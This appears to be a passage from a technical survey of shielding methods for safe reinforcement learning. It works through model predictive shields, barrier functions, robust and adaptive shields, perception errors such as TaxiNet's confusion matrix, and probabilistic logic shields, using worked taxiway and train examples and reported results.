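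Symbolic rules are also useful when the requirement changes. The stopping point e is a variable that the network's scheduler sets, and the proof holds for any value. If the scheduler moves e further away, the shield can use the new value immediately. If the scheduler moves it closer, the guarantee still holds only if the train can stop before the new point. A table computed from a safety game has the old rule built in, so engineers would have to solve the game again or prepare a table for each rule in advance.

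### Model predictive shielding

Model predictive shielding checks each action by simulating an escape from the state it leads to. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, assumes known, deterministic dynamics and a backup controller. He also requires a set of *invariant states*, from which the backup controller can keep the system safe forever, such as states where a robot stands still. A state is *recoverable* if the backup controller reaches an invariant state from it within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. At each step, the shield

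1. predicts the state that the agent's action would lead to,
2. simulates the backup controller from there for up to N steps,
3. executes the agent's action if that state is recoverable, and otherwise lets the backup controller act for this step.

If the system starts in an invariant state, it remains safe forever. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues this by induction. Every recoverable state is safe, and the backup controller leads from one recoverable state to another, so a safe fallback is always available.

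On the taxiway with reliable steering, the five straight states are invariant because the aircraft can hold its course. The backup controller straightens out and then holds. If the agent chooses hold at (4, +1), the shield executes left instead, because holding would take the aircraft to (5, +1), from which the simulated backup leaves the pavement. If the agent chooses right at (4, 0), the shield permits the turn, because the aircraft reaches (4, +1), from which the backup gets to (5, 0). In this case the method allows exactly the same actions as the safety game, without computing the winning region.

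The shield would allow fewer actions with a worse backup controller. If the backup could only hold the current heading, no state with a non-zero heading would be recoverable, and the shield would block every turn. Model predictive shielding therefore doesn't guarantee minimum interference, because it blocks safe actions if its backup controller can't recover from them.

The advantage is speed, because the work per decision grows linearly with N, while verifying a controller for all states in advance can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The recovery part of the backup controller can be an unverified neural network, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. The invariant states still require proof, which is hardest when the resting position is unstable, as with a pole balanced on a cart. Bastani's method for such cases requires polynomial dynamics.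 For other dynamics he uses local approximations, and the theoretical guarantee no longer holds.

Bastani also explicitly assumes that perception is accurate and the positions of obstacles are known, even though the robot may enter unfamiliar surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues did not include this in their list of assumptions.

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with partly random behavior. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) drops the requirement of known dynamics. Its shield simulates the backup controller using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. The shield predicts a region that the system should stay in with, for example, 99.99% confidence, and requires recovery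 with high probability instead of certainty. Running these simulations at every step takes up most of the training time. Feng and colleagues object that methods based on learning Gaussian processes lack rigorous guarantees under assumptions that engineers can easily check.

### Control barrier functions

Control engineers have their own version of a shield, the control barrier function. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive only where the system is safe. For the train, a suitable choice is the distance left over after braking,

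h = e − x − v²/(2B).

An action is acceptable if it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. With α = 0.1 per second, the spare distance may shrink by at most 10% of its current value per second. It therefore shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero and never becomes negative. For a moving train, the condition limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ B(αh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s with B = 1 m/s², the train may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² when it has 400 metres to spare. With 200 metres it may keep its speed but not accelerate, with 100 it must brake at half strength, and with none it must brake fully. The barrier function tightens the limit gradually, while the shield for the two-choice train blocks acceleration at a single threshold.

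A controller typically replaces an unacceptable action with the closest acceptable one, as in projection. Könighofer and colleagues mention a method that uses barrier functions to detect a learning agent's unsafe actions and to guide its behaviour. The basic method needs the equations of motion, the true state and a valid function h, and finding h can be as hard as finding the condition for a proof. The inequality must also hold at every instant, but a computer usually updates its command once per cycle, so engineers must add a margin. A version for inaccurate sensors needs a further margin for measurement error.

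### Learning an automaton from experience

All these methods except the one with Gaussian processes start from equations, whereas Waga and colleagues assume almost no knowledge of the system. Their *dynamic shielding* records the agent's actions and the environment's responses, learns an automaton from them, solves a safety game on the automaton, and repeats this as training continues.

The learning algorithm first arranges all recorded runs in a tree, with a separate state for each history. It then merges states that seem to behave alike. Suppose an aircraft with reliable steering starts at (3, 0) and the recordings show only whether it is on the pavement. The histories "right" and "hold, right" both lead to (3, +1). Once the algorithm merges their states, an accident recorded after one history also counts as evidence of danger after the other.

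The standard algorithm merges two states unless they differ in the data, which causes errors early in training. The aircraft is still on the pavement for several steps after both "hold" and "right", so the algorithm might merge (3, 0) with (3, +1) and treat a straight course as dangerous. Waga and colleagues therefore require a long enough sequence of matching actions and responses before the algorithm merges two states. They also treat any action the agent has never tried in a state as safe, because otherwise the shield would prevent exploration.

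Under this second rule, the shield learns from accidents. It treats (5, +1) as dangerous only after the recordings show an accident for each of the three commands, though the accidents may come from different histories that the algorithm has merged. Waga and colleagues prove safety only in the limit, provided that the agent eventually explores all available actions and that episodes are long enough to reach every state. They also assume that the environment is deterministic given the agent's action and the environment's own action, both of which the shield observes, and they removed other randomness from their test problems.

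In all seven test environments, agents with the dynamic shield had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour, averaged over 30 runs. The reduction was about 77% in a car-racing game but only about 20% in a grid world with two robots, where the number of such episodes fell from 6,996 to 5,623. That many accidents would be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real taxiway. The final policy in the grid world was also safe less often with the dynamic shield, in 73% of test episodes compared with 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that incorrect generalisation also blocked useful exploration there. In a taxi game, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%.

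### Shielding against every plausible model

When the environment is random, the simplest approach is to estimate each probability from data and use the estimates as if they were exact. Suppose engineers test a steering command ten times on the failing taxiway. They see no failures with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and in that case they estimate the failure rate as zero. Their shield then treats a left turn at (2, 0) as risk-free, although its true risk is 0.09.

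*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with an interval. A 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0.31 after ten tests without a failure, and from about 0.05 to 0.18 after 100 tests with ten failures. Together, the intervals for all states and actions define a set of models that contains the true model with a chosen confidence. To reach 95% confidence for the whole set, each interval must be wider than in this example.

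The shield then protects against the worst model in the set. As with known probabilities, it uses a risk budget for the whole run, but now the *worst-case* average of the next budgets must not exceed the current budget. For example, suppose the budget is 0.05 and two failures in a row after a left turn at (3, 0) would cause an accident. With the first interval, the worst-case risk is 0.31², or almost 0.1, so the shield blocks the turn. With the second, it is about 0.03, so the shield allows the turn. The true risk is 0.009, so the shield is still cautious, but it no longer confines the aircraft to a straight course.

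If the true model is in the set, any policy the shield permits keeps the probability of a violation within the limit. Under some technical conditions, the shield also permits every policy that is safe for all models in the set. Heck and colleagues' result about interference does not rule this out, because the agent divides its budget in advance.

Data alone can't prove that an event is impossible. A thousand successful commands don't rule out a rare failure that sends the aircraft in the wrong direction. Engineers must therefore either know in advance which moves are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible move. With a minimum of 0.01, for example, a single 95% interval excludes an unseen outcome after 368 tests with the same result.

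Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the methods on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With small and moderate samples, the shields built on point estimates frequently missed the required safety level, though their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level in the tests, but their agents earned less reward when there were few samples, and in one version of *Pac-Man* the intervals were at first too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. With more data, the robust shields' results came close to those of a shield built with the true probabilities.

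Each safety rate comes from only 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. The failure of point estimates is still expected on statistical grounds, because a shield that treats an estimate as exact has no protection when the estimate is too low.

### Updating the shield during training

The robust method samples from a simulator that can start in any state. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues instead assume that every episode begins in the same initial state, as it often would on a real system. They also assume that the shield's designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

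Their program computes its first shield without any data. Almost every action then seems too risky, so the shield falls back on allowing those whose estimated safety is within 0.01 of the best. After the agent trains for 1,000 episodes, the program uses the recorded moves to narrow its intervals and compute a new shield. It repeats this cycle until training ends. The default intervals have no statistical guarantee. A version with a guarantee needs more data, and its estimates sometimes stayed too imprecise to be useful.

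A cautious shield can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one nobody has tested. If it blocks both, the agent never collects the data that would show when an untested action is harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and choose any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions after the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of the five test environments, it missed better routes as a result.

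In most environments, training with the adaptive shield caused about as many violations as training with a shield that had the true probabilities. The effect on reward varied. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. It was unsafe in 4.5% with the true probabilities and about 4% with the adaptive shield, but the reward was 19.86 with the true probabilities and 8.27 with the adaptive shield.

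More caution did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent found an imperfect route early and followed it often. This narrowed the intervals along the route, so the route seemed safer than untested alternatives and the shield kept the agent on it.

The horizon also affected the results. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that carries a small risk at each of 100 steps. The table shows the reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

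| Horizon | Crossroads | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57, 40.1% | 24.61, 47.1% |
| 75 | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12, 0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12, 0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a shield with a horizon of 75 steps still allowed the risky road because too much of the danger lay beyond those steps.

### Where the data about danger come from

A shield should prevent accidents from the first step of training, but a shield learned from data needs information about danger before it can prevent anything. Each method gets this information from a different source.

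| Method | Required in advance | Early exploration | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton and Platzer | Proven equations | Safe if the equations are right | Absolute |
| Feng and colleagues | Form of the equations, first bounds, noise | Cautious, then freer | Holds with high probability |
| Bastani | Exact dynamics, backup controller | Training in a simulator | Absolute |
| Waga and colleagues | A safety rule and observable responses | Untried actions allowed, so accidents happen | Only in the limit |
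| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Possible moves or a minimum probability | Samples from a simulator or earlier runs | Risk limit, with chosen confidence |
| Brorholt and colleagues | Possible moves | 5% of steps unshielded | None during training |

Collecting samples in a simulator avoids real accidents, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's probabilities. If the steering fails in 5% of simulated commands and 10% of real ones, more simulated samples make the engineers more confident in the wrong failure rate. Recordings of earlier real runs avoid this error, but those runs carried the risk of real accidents.

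The circularity is weakest when engineers can study a danger from a safe distance. Feng and colleagues' train can measure its brakes far from the stopping point, because θ and φ are the same everywhere on the track. Similarly, if steering on the taxiway fails equally often in every state, engineers can test it by turning right at (1, 0), where almost the whole pavement lies ahead. Each test has a risk of about 0.00009, so 100 tests have a total risk of just under 1%. The robust and adaptive methods estimate every combination of state and action separately, so tests at (1, 0) don't narrow their interval for the command left at (4, +1). Narrowing that interval requires data from (4, +1) itself, where one failed command makes disaster certain.

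## What goes wrong when the shield misreads the current state?

Even the shields that learn their model from data take the true current state as input. If a camera and a neural network supply that state, the input is only an estimate, and the shield can allow an action that is safe in the estimated state but unsafe in the aircraft's true state.

### A correct answer for the wrong state

On the taxiway with reliable steering, a shield given the true state prevents all accidents. An aircraft at (1, 0) is at the left edge and pointing straight ahead, so the shield should forbid left. But if the camera system reports (2, 0), where every command is safe, the shield allows left, and going left takes the aircraft to (1, −1). From there, the next step takes it off the pavement whatever the agent commands, even if every later reading is correct.

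The correctness proof relies on each allowed action leading from one winning state to another. If s is the true state and ŝ the estimate, the shield checks that δ(ŝ, a) is in the winning region, but the aircraft moves to δ(s, a). The check applies to that move only if ŝ = s. Scarbro and colleagues therefore call perception perfect only if the system returns the correct state for every observation that any state can produce. A single possible image that the network misreads violates this condition, however rare the image is. Their bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ on the accident probability also requires perfect perception, and they point out that it does not apply to the camera-guided agent in their experiments.

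Rare errors get many chances to occur. Suppose an agent at (1, 0) turns left whenever the shield allows it and otherwise holds its course. If the camera system misreads (1, 0) as (2, 0) with probability 0.02 at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of a fatal left turn within 50 steps is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An agent that prefers the centre line would rarely be at (1, 0) and would have no reason to turn left there. But the original guarantee held for any agent, including an untrained one.

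Many misreadings do no harm. In nine of the 13 winning states every command is safe, so an error there cannot cause an accident at that step. An error is dangerous only if it makes the shield allow a command that it would forbid in the true state. Reading (2, 0) as (1, 0), for example, is not dangerous because it only prevents the agent from turning left.

A post-shield can also turn a good command into a bad one. Suppose an aircraft is at (2, −1) and the agent correctly commands right, but the camera system mixes up left and right and reports (4, +1). The shield replaces right with left, and the aircraft runs off the pavement, which it would not have done without the shield.

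### TaxiNet and its confusion matrix

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the aircraft takes a colour picture, and a 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres (the cross-track error) and its angle to the line in degrees (the heading error). A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

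An exact model of this loop would have to describe every picture the camera might take. Păsăreanu's team instead replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divide the two outputs into classes, run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and count how often each true class produces each estimate. These counts form a *confusion matrix*. The matrix for heading is below, with class names from Scarbro and colleagues' later model of the task.

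| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

Each percentage is a count divided by its row total, and it estimates an *emission probability*, the probability of a particular reading given the true state. The table stays small however large the network is, and building it requires only the network's outputs. Standard software can then combine the table with the aircraft's movements to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway.

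TaxiNet got 70% of these headings right, but its errors affect the shield more in some states than in others. Suppose the aircraft on the exact taxiway has TaxiNet's heading errors but always reads its position correctly. At (4, +1) only left is safe, but 48% of the time the system reads the heading as straight or left, and the shield then allows every command. At the mirror-image state (2, −1), the corresponding misreading happens only 4% of the time. At (1, 0) the shield wrongly allows left in 2% of readings. In another 30% it receives the dangerous state (1, −1) and allows no command, so the aircraft gets stuck even though it is not in danger.

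For simplicity, Păsăreanu and colleagues model errors in position and heading as independent. But one bad image could make both estimates wrong, and a matrix for position and heading together would capture that.

### Why an estimate can be wrong

Some states look the same to a sensor. If it measures the distance to the centre line but not the side, positions 2 and 4 give the same reading. Scarbro and Mangal call this aliasing, and one of their test problems has 50 states but only three possible observations. A better network does not help, because the sensor's signal lacks the information needed to distinguish the states. Earlier readings and commands sometimes provide it. For example, an aircraft that started at position 3 and steered left is at position 2, not 4.

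Misclassification occurs when the picture contains the necessary information but the network gives the wrong answer. More training data or a better network can reduce these errors.

Engineers also estimate the error rates from a finite number of images, so they can miss a rare misreading. TaxiNet never read a left heading as a right heading in 2,101 attempts, but the 95% confidence interval for that error rate extends to about 0.18%.

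### Errors that persist

All the calculations above treat errors as independent of one another. Păsăreanu and colleagues likewise assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. On a real taxiway, successive images are taken through the same lens in similar light and weather, so their errors are not independent. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A model built from equal numbers of both would use an accuracy of about 73% at every step, which is well below the true figure in bright conditions and well above it in dark ones.

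When perception errors persist throughout a run, accidents can be less frequent but harder to prevent. Suppose glare is present throughout 2% of runs, and in those runs the camera system always reads (1, 0) as (2, 0). The average error rate is still 2%, but the agent that turns left whenever it can now has an accident in 2% of runs, instead of 64% with independent errors. Taking five readings at each step and using the majority would cut the 64% to about 0.4%, but it wouldn't reduce the 2%, because glare makes all five readings wrong together.

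The same problem affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues add to TaxiNet. It checks whether the network is likely to be reliable on the current image. If the check fails, the system takes another picture, and after a set number of failures it aborts. In the test data, 82.1% of images passed. If every new picture had the same chance of passing, three failures in a row would occur 0.6% of the time. In the dark or with a dirty lens, one failure makes the next more likely, so the system would abort more often than the model predicts.

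Watson and colleagues build a separate confusion matrix for each environmental condition, which lets them calculate the risk of a sequence such as 20 bright steps followed by 10 dark ones. They also derive bounds for when the order of conditions isn't known in advance. An expert has to list the conditions and supply images of each. Within a condition, the model still treats errors as independent from step to step, so it doesn't account for the repeated errors caused by a smear on the lens unless the expert lists the smear as a condition.

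### Two kinds of distribution shift

Error rates measured in testing may also fail to hold when the agent is in use. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two reasons. In *control-based shift*, a new policy takes the agent to different states, while the emission probabilities stay the same. In *deployment shift*, the emission probabilities themselves change.

Control-based shift matters because it changes what a reading means. Suppose the system misreads (1, 0) as (2, 0) 2% of the time, always reads (2, 0) correctly, and never reports (2, 0) in any other state. If the agent spends equal time in the two states, about 2% of the (2, 0) readings are wrong. If a new policy keeps close to the edge and spends nine times as long at (1, 0), the share rises to

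(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1) ≈ 15%.

A shield can cause this shift even when the camera and the network stay the same, because blocking actions changes which states the agent visits. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method, which initially calibrates the perception system on images from an unshielded agent that acts at random.

Scarbro and Mangal address this by estimating the error rates separately for each state, because these rates do not depend on how often the agent visits that state. How well this works depends on how well the states describe what the camera records. For example, "position 1" covers a range of distances. If a new policy keeps to the outer end of that range, where the view may be worse, the error rate for position 1 can still change.

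Deployment shift occurs when, for example, an airport repaints its lines or snow covers them. Scarbro and Mangal also include the gap between the estimated and true rates that remains with any finite sample. Confidence intervals work well for that gap but poorly for snow, because images taken in summer can't be used to bound the error rate in winter.

### Why better dynamics or a stricter threshold is not enough

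In the example with the 64% accident risk, the shield already had an exact model of the steering and a risk tolerance of zero. It applies both to the state it receives, so neither can correct an error in that state.

In the failing version of the taxiway, a stricter threshold means the camera system has to make a larger error before the aircraft is exposed. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks left at (1, 0) but allows it at (3, 0), so an error of two positions is enough. With a threshold of 0.001, the shield allows left only at (4, 0) and (5, 0), so it takes an error of three positions. This helps if large errors are rare, but the stricter shield also forbids every turn from the centre line. Designers can add such a margin on purpose, but to choose its size they need to know how wrong the estimates can be.

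An accurate model of the dynamics can help a shield detect misreadings if the shield also has memory. If an aircraft with reliable steering was certainly at (1, 0) and held its course, it is still there, and a reading of (2, 0) must be an error. A shield that looks up each reading in a table cannot make this inference. The 2017 design has memory, but an impossible reading sends it to the paradise state, which switches the shield off. A more exact model rules out more readings, so camera errors would switch the shield off more often.

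### Trust, weigh, cover or bound

A designer who can't remove perception errors has to decide how the shield should treat them. Suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be at (1, 0) or (2, 0) before the camera takes a picture, the reading is (2, 0), and the agent tries to turn left. With the 2% misreading rate, there is a 2% chance that the aircraft is actually at (1, 0), where turning left is fatal.

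| Option | Rule for allowing left | Needed in advance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Left is safe in the reported state | Nothing more | Allow |
| Weigh | Left is safe with a probability of at least 95% | Error rates and the probability of each state | Allow (98%) |
| Cover | Left is safe in every state of a chosen set, here (1, 0) and (2, 0) | A way to choose the set | Block |
| Bound | Left is safe with a probability of at least 95% for every plausible error rate | Ranges for the error rates | Depends on the data |

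Treating the perceived state as correct is reasonable when errors are very rare or harmless, but the shield's guarantee then depends entirely on the perception system. Weighing the possible states by their probability uses more information, but the shield can fail if that information is wrong. For example, under the policy that keeps close to the edge, turning left is safe with a probability of only 85%, so a shield that still uses probabilities based on the old policy allows a turn it should block.

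Bounding accounts for how much data the engineers have. If they saw two misreadings in 100 images, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate reaches 7%. Turning left may then be safe with a probability of only 93%, so the shield blocks it. After 20 misreadings in 1,000 images, the interval reaches only 3.1%, so the probability is at least 96.9% and the shield allows the turn. On TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal compare shields that weigh, cover and bound. Scarbro and colleagues use a trusting shield as their baseline.

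Once the set of possible states is fixed, the shield doesn't need exact probabilities to cover them, but a large set can leave the agent with no allowed command. If both (2, −1) and (4, +1) are possible, the shield must block every command, because only right is safe at (2, −1) and only left is safe at (4, +1).

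## Can a shield take its facts from a neural network?

A shield's rules refer to facts such as "the aircraft is at position 1", and an agent with a camera has to get these facts from a neural network. Researchers have connected the shield to the network by bounding the network's error, by learning the environment's behaviour together with perception, and by using the network's probabilities to make risky actions rarer.

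### An object detector with a bounded error

The most direct approach is to give a formally verified shield the output of an object detector. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) does this with Fulton and Platzer's controller monitor, which needs the exact state. At each step, the detector extracts the positions of the safety-relevant objects from the image, and the monitor checks the agent's action against them. If the action fails the check, the program executes a randomly chosen safe action. The agent learns from the whole image, so the detector can ignore objects that matter only for the reward.

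The guarantee requires a precise condition on the detector. Let oᵢ be the true position of object i and ψ(s)ᵢ the position that the detector extracts from image s. Then for every safety-relevant object

‖ψ(s)ᵢ − oᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the detector finds every object and places it within a distance ε of its true position. Engineers add this error to the rule as a margin. In the train example, if the measured distance can be wrong by 5 metres, the shield must require 266.5 metres instead of 261.5 before it allows acceleration. If the detector locates both the train and the stopping point, it must place each within 2.5 metres, because the two errors can add up to 5 metres.

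The bound fails if the detector misses an object even once, and the detector used here reports an object only where its score is at least 0.5. A valid bound can also be too wide to be useful. TaxiNet misclassified 211 right headings as left, so a valid bound on its heading error would have to span all three headings.

The safety theorem is also about the detected positions. It applies to the true positions only if the rule includes the margin. The model of motion must also cover how detected positions change from one image to the next. The detected position of a parked car may change by up to 2ε between two images, so a model in which parked cars never move doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, even though it describes the real cars correctly.

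Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". They trained the detector on synthetic images made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. They then compared PPO with and without the monitor in four simulated environments. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

| Environment | Final reward without / with monitor | Unsafe actions in training without / with monitor |
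|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs, avoid Os | 10.5 / 10.5 | 7,500 / 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 / 967 | 13,983 / 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 / 0.228 | 3,733 / 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 / −0.225 | 3,819 / 0 |

In the last environment, hitting an obstacle creates new messes that the agent can clean up for more reward, so an unshielded agent may benefit from collisions, but the monitor prevented them all. However, the objects had a constant size and a simple appearance, and the paper doesn't report how large the detector's errors were. The results show that the method works when detection is easy, but not how often a real camera system's errors would exceed the bound.

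### Imagining violations in a learned world model

Hunt and colleagues still need equations of motion. *Latent shielding*, which Chloe He and colleagues introduce in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, learns the dynamics as well. It builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns a *world model* from its own experience. The model compresses the current image and the history before it into a list of numbers, the latent state. It can then predict the next latent state for any action without the next image. Latent shielding adds a network that predicts whether a latent state violates the safety rule. Training this network requires the environment to report at every step whether the agent has broken the rule.

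When the agent proposes an action, the shield proceeds as follows:

1. It samples 10 or 20 imagined futures, each 2 or 6 steps long, in which the agent continues with its own policy.
2. It calculates the share of futures that contain a predicted violation.
3. If the share exceeds a threshold, it tries other actions until it finds a safe future. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

Because the latent state includes the history, the model could in principle learn to discount a reading that the earlier ones rule out.

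The shield no longer gives any guarantee for the real environment, partly because of sampling error. With 10 futures and a threshold of 0.15, it intervenes only if at least two futures contain a violation, so an action with a 20% risk passes 38% of the time even if the world model is perfect. Taking more samples solves this problem, since about 740 are enough to estimate a risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. However, this is the risk inside the world model, which can be wrong about the real environment. If the model mistakes (1, 0) for (2, 0), the aircraft stays on the pavement after the left turn in all 740 simulated futures.

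He's team acknowledges that safety depends on how faithfully the model captures the true dynamics, and leaves open whether a verifiable version is possible. Goodall and Belardinelli pursue a related design in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) applies the approach to computer games. Goodall and Belardinelli's later paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), aims for probabilistic guarantees. Any such guarantee has to bound the model's error as well as the sampling error. If the model's probability for every event at the next step is within η of the true one, its estimate of the risk over H steps is off by at most Hη. With η = 0.01 and H = 20, that bound is already 0.2, and engineers need real data to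 establish η.

He et al. tested latent shielding in a grid world with 64 × 64-pixel images and in a task where a car whose controls sometimes stick must stop at the edge of a cliff. The car's agent receives the exact distance and speed, so only the grid world tests perception from images. They also tested a shield that looks ahead by running the real simulator. Each table cell shows the results with no shield, the latent shield and the simulator-based shield, averaged over five agents.

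| Environment | Violations in training | Violations per test episode | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306 / 1,262 / 0 | 2.25 / 0.30 / 0 | 13,148 / 15,067 / 12,468 |
| Newly generated grids | 15,309 / 14,018 / 0 | 33.7 / 4.5 / 0 | 6,825 / 8,084 / 1,938 |
| Car, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 / 58 / 24 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 10.76 / 8.57 / 10.50 |
| Car, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 / 92 / 80 | 0.54 / 0.18 / 0.22 | 6.63 / 8.10 / 7.10 |

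The latent shield made trained agents much safer in the grid worlds, but it reduced training violations by only 8% when the grid kept changing. Its agent has to break the rule to learn what a violation looks like. The agent with the simulator-based shield never entered an unsafe square, and possibly for that reason, its world model predicted later images less accurately.

### Reweighting actions with a logic program

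Instead of sorting actions into allowed and forbidden ones, a *probabilistic logic shield* changes how often the agent takes each of them. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, define the shielded policy π⁺ as

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) · π(a|s) / P(safe|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the original policy gives to action a, P(safe|s, a) is the probability that the action is safe, and P(safe|s) is the average of these safety probabilities under the original policy. Actions safer than average become more likely and the others less likely.

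A program in ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, computes the safety probabilities. It contains the policy, the facts from the sensors, and the safety rules. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a sensor network gives a 0.8 probability of an obstacle in front of a car, and a rule gives a 0.9 probability of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

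On the taxiway with reliable steering, suppose the network gives a probability of 0.2 to (1, 0), where left is fatal, and 0.8 to (2, 0), where every command is safe. The agent has no preference among the three commands. The program is

```
1/3::act(left); 1/3::act(hold); 1/3::act(right).
0.2::at(1,0); 0.8::at(2,0).
unsafe :- at(1,0), act(left).
safe :- not(unsafe).
```

The number before each double colon is a probability, exactly one alternative on each of the first two lines is true, and ":-" means "if". There are six combinations of a command and a state. Only left at (1, 0) is unsafe, with probability 0.2/3 = 0.067, so P(safe|s) is 0.933. The new probability of left is

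0.8 × 0.333 / 0.933 = 0.286.

The shield lowers the probability of the risky command from 0.333 to 0.286 but doesn't block it. The chance of a fatal turn at this step falls only from 6.7% to 5.7%. A shield with a risk threshold of 0.05 would have blocked the command, because the command's risk is 0.2.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original one, as measured by the program. In the example, average safety rises from 0.933 to 0.943. The guarantee is relative to the original policy and does not limit the risk itself. If (2, −1) and (4, +1) are equally likely, the shield rules out hold, which is fatal in both cases, and gives left and right a probability of one half each, so the agent can act but leaves the pavement half the time.

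### Training through the shield

The shield has a larger effect over the course of training, because the agent learns from the program's safety probabilities. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust a network's parameters to make rewarding actions more likely. In its basic form, the direction of the adjustment is

E[Σ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where Ψₜ estimates the return and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the parameters. Yang and colleagues replace π with π⁺. They can do this because software compiles the ProbLog program into an arithmetic circuit, and derivatives can pass through the circuit to the policy network. The algorithm then updates the same policy that chose the actions. If it updated π with actions drawn from π⁺, it would violate PPO's assumption about who chose the training data. Hunt and colleagues avoid this mismatch differently, by treating the random replacement of unsafe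 actions as part of the environment.

The reward alone could still teach the agent to take risks. Left is safe 80% of the time in the example, and if it pays well, the gradient makes it more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a *safety loss*,

L = −log P⁺(safe|s),

where P⁺(safe|s) is the average safety under the shielded policy. The loss is zero for a completely safe policy and 0.059 in the example. Training raises the expected return and lowers L, with a coefficient α that sets the weight of the loss. The program calculates the safety of every action, so the agent can learn to avoid left without ever taking it. As the original policy's preference for left falls, its shielded probability falls below 0.286 too.

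They also prove that training converges to an optimal policy, but the proof assumes perfect safety information in every state, so it doesn't cover a shield that relies on a fallible camera.

### How much did sensor noise matter?

Yang and colleagues tested the method in two versions of each of three games. In *Stars*, the agent collects stars and avoids stationary fires. In *Pacman*, the fires move. In *Car Racing*, the car must stay off the grass. They compared the logic shield with a rejection shield in the style of Hunt and colleagues, which used the same rules but rounded each sensor probability to 0 or 1. The table shows violations over 600,000 training steps, averaged over five runs and scaled so that 1 is the top of each game's range.

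| Environment | No shield | Rejection shield, exact / noisy sensors | Logic shield, exact / noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stars*, reliable actions | 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| *Stars*, random effects | 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.35 |
| *Pacman*, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| *Pacman*, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| *Car Racing*, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.18 |
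| *Car Racing*, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

The logic shield did better than the rejection shield in five of the six environments, without lowering the average return. But many violations remained. In *Pacman* with one ghost, a score of 0.65 means about 4,500 violations, because the top of the range is 7,000.

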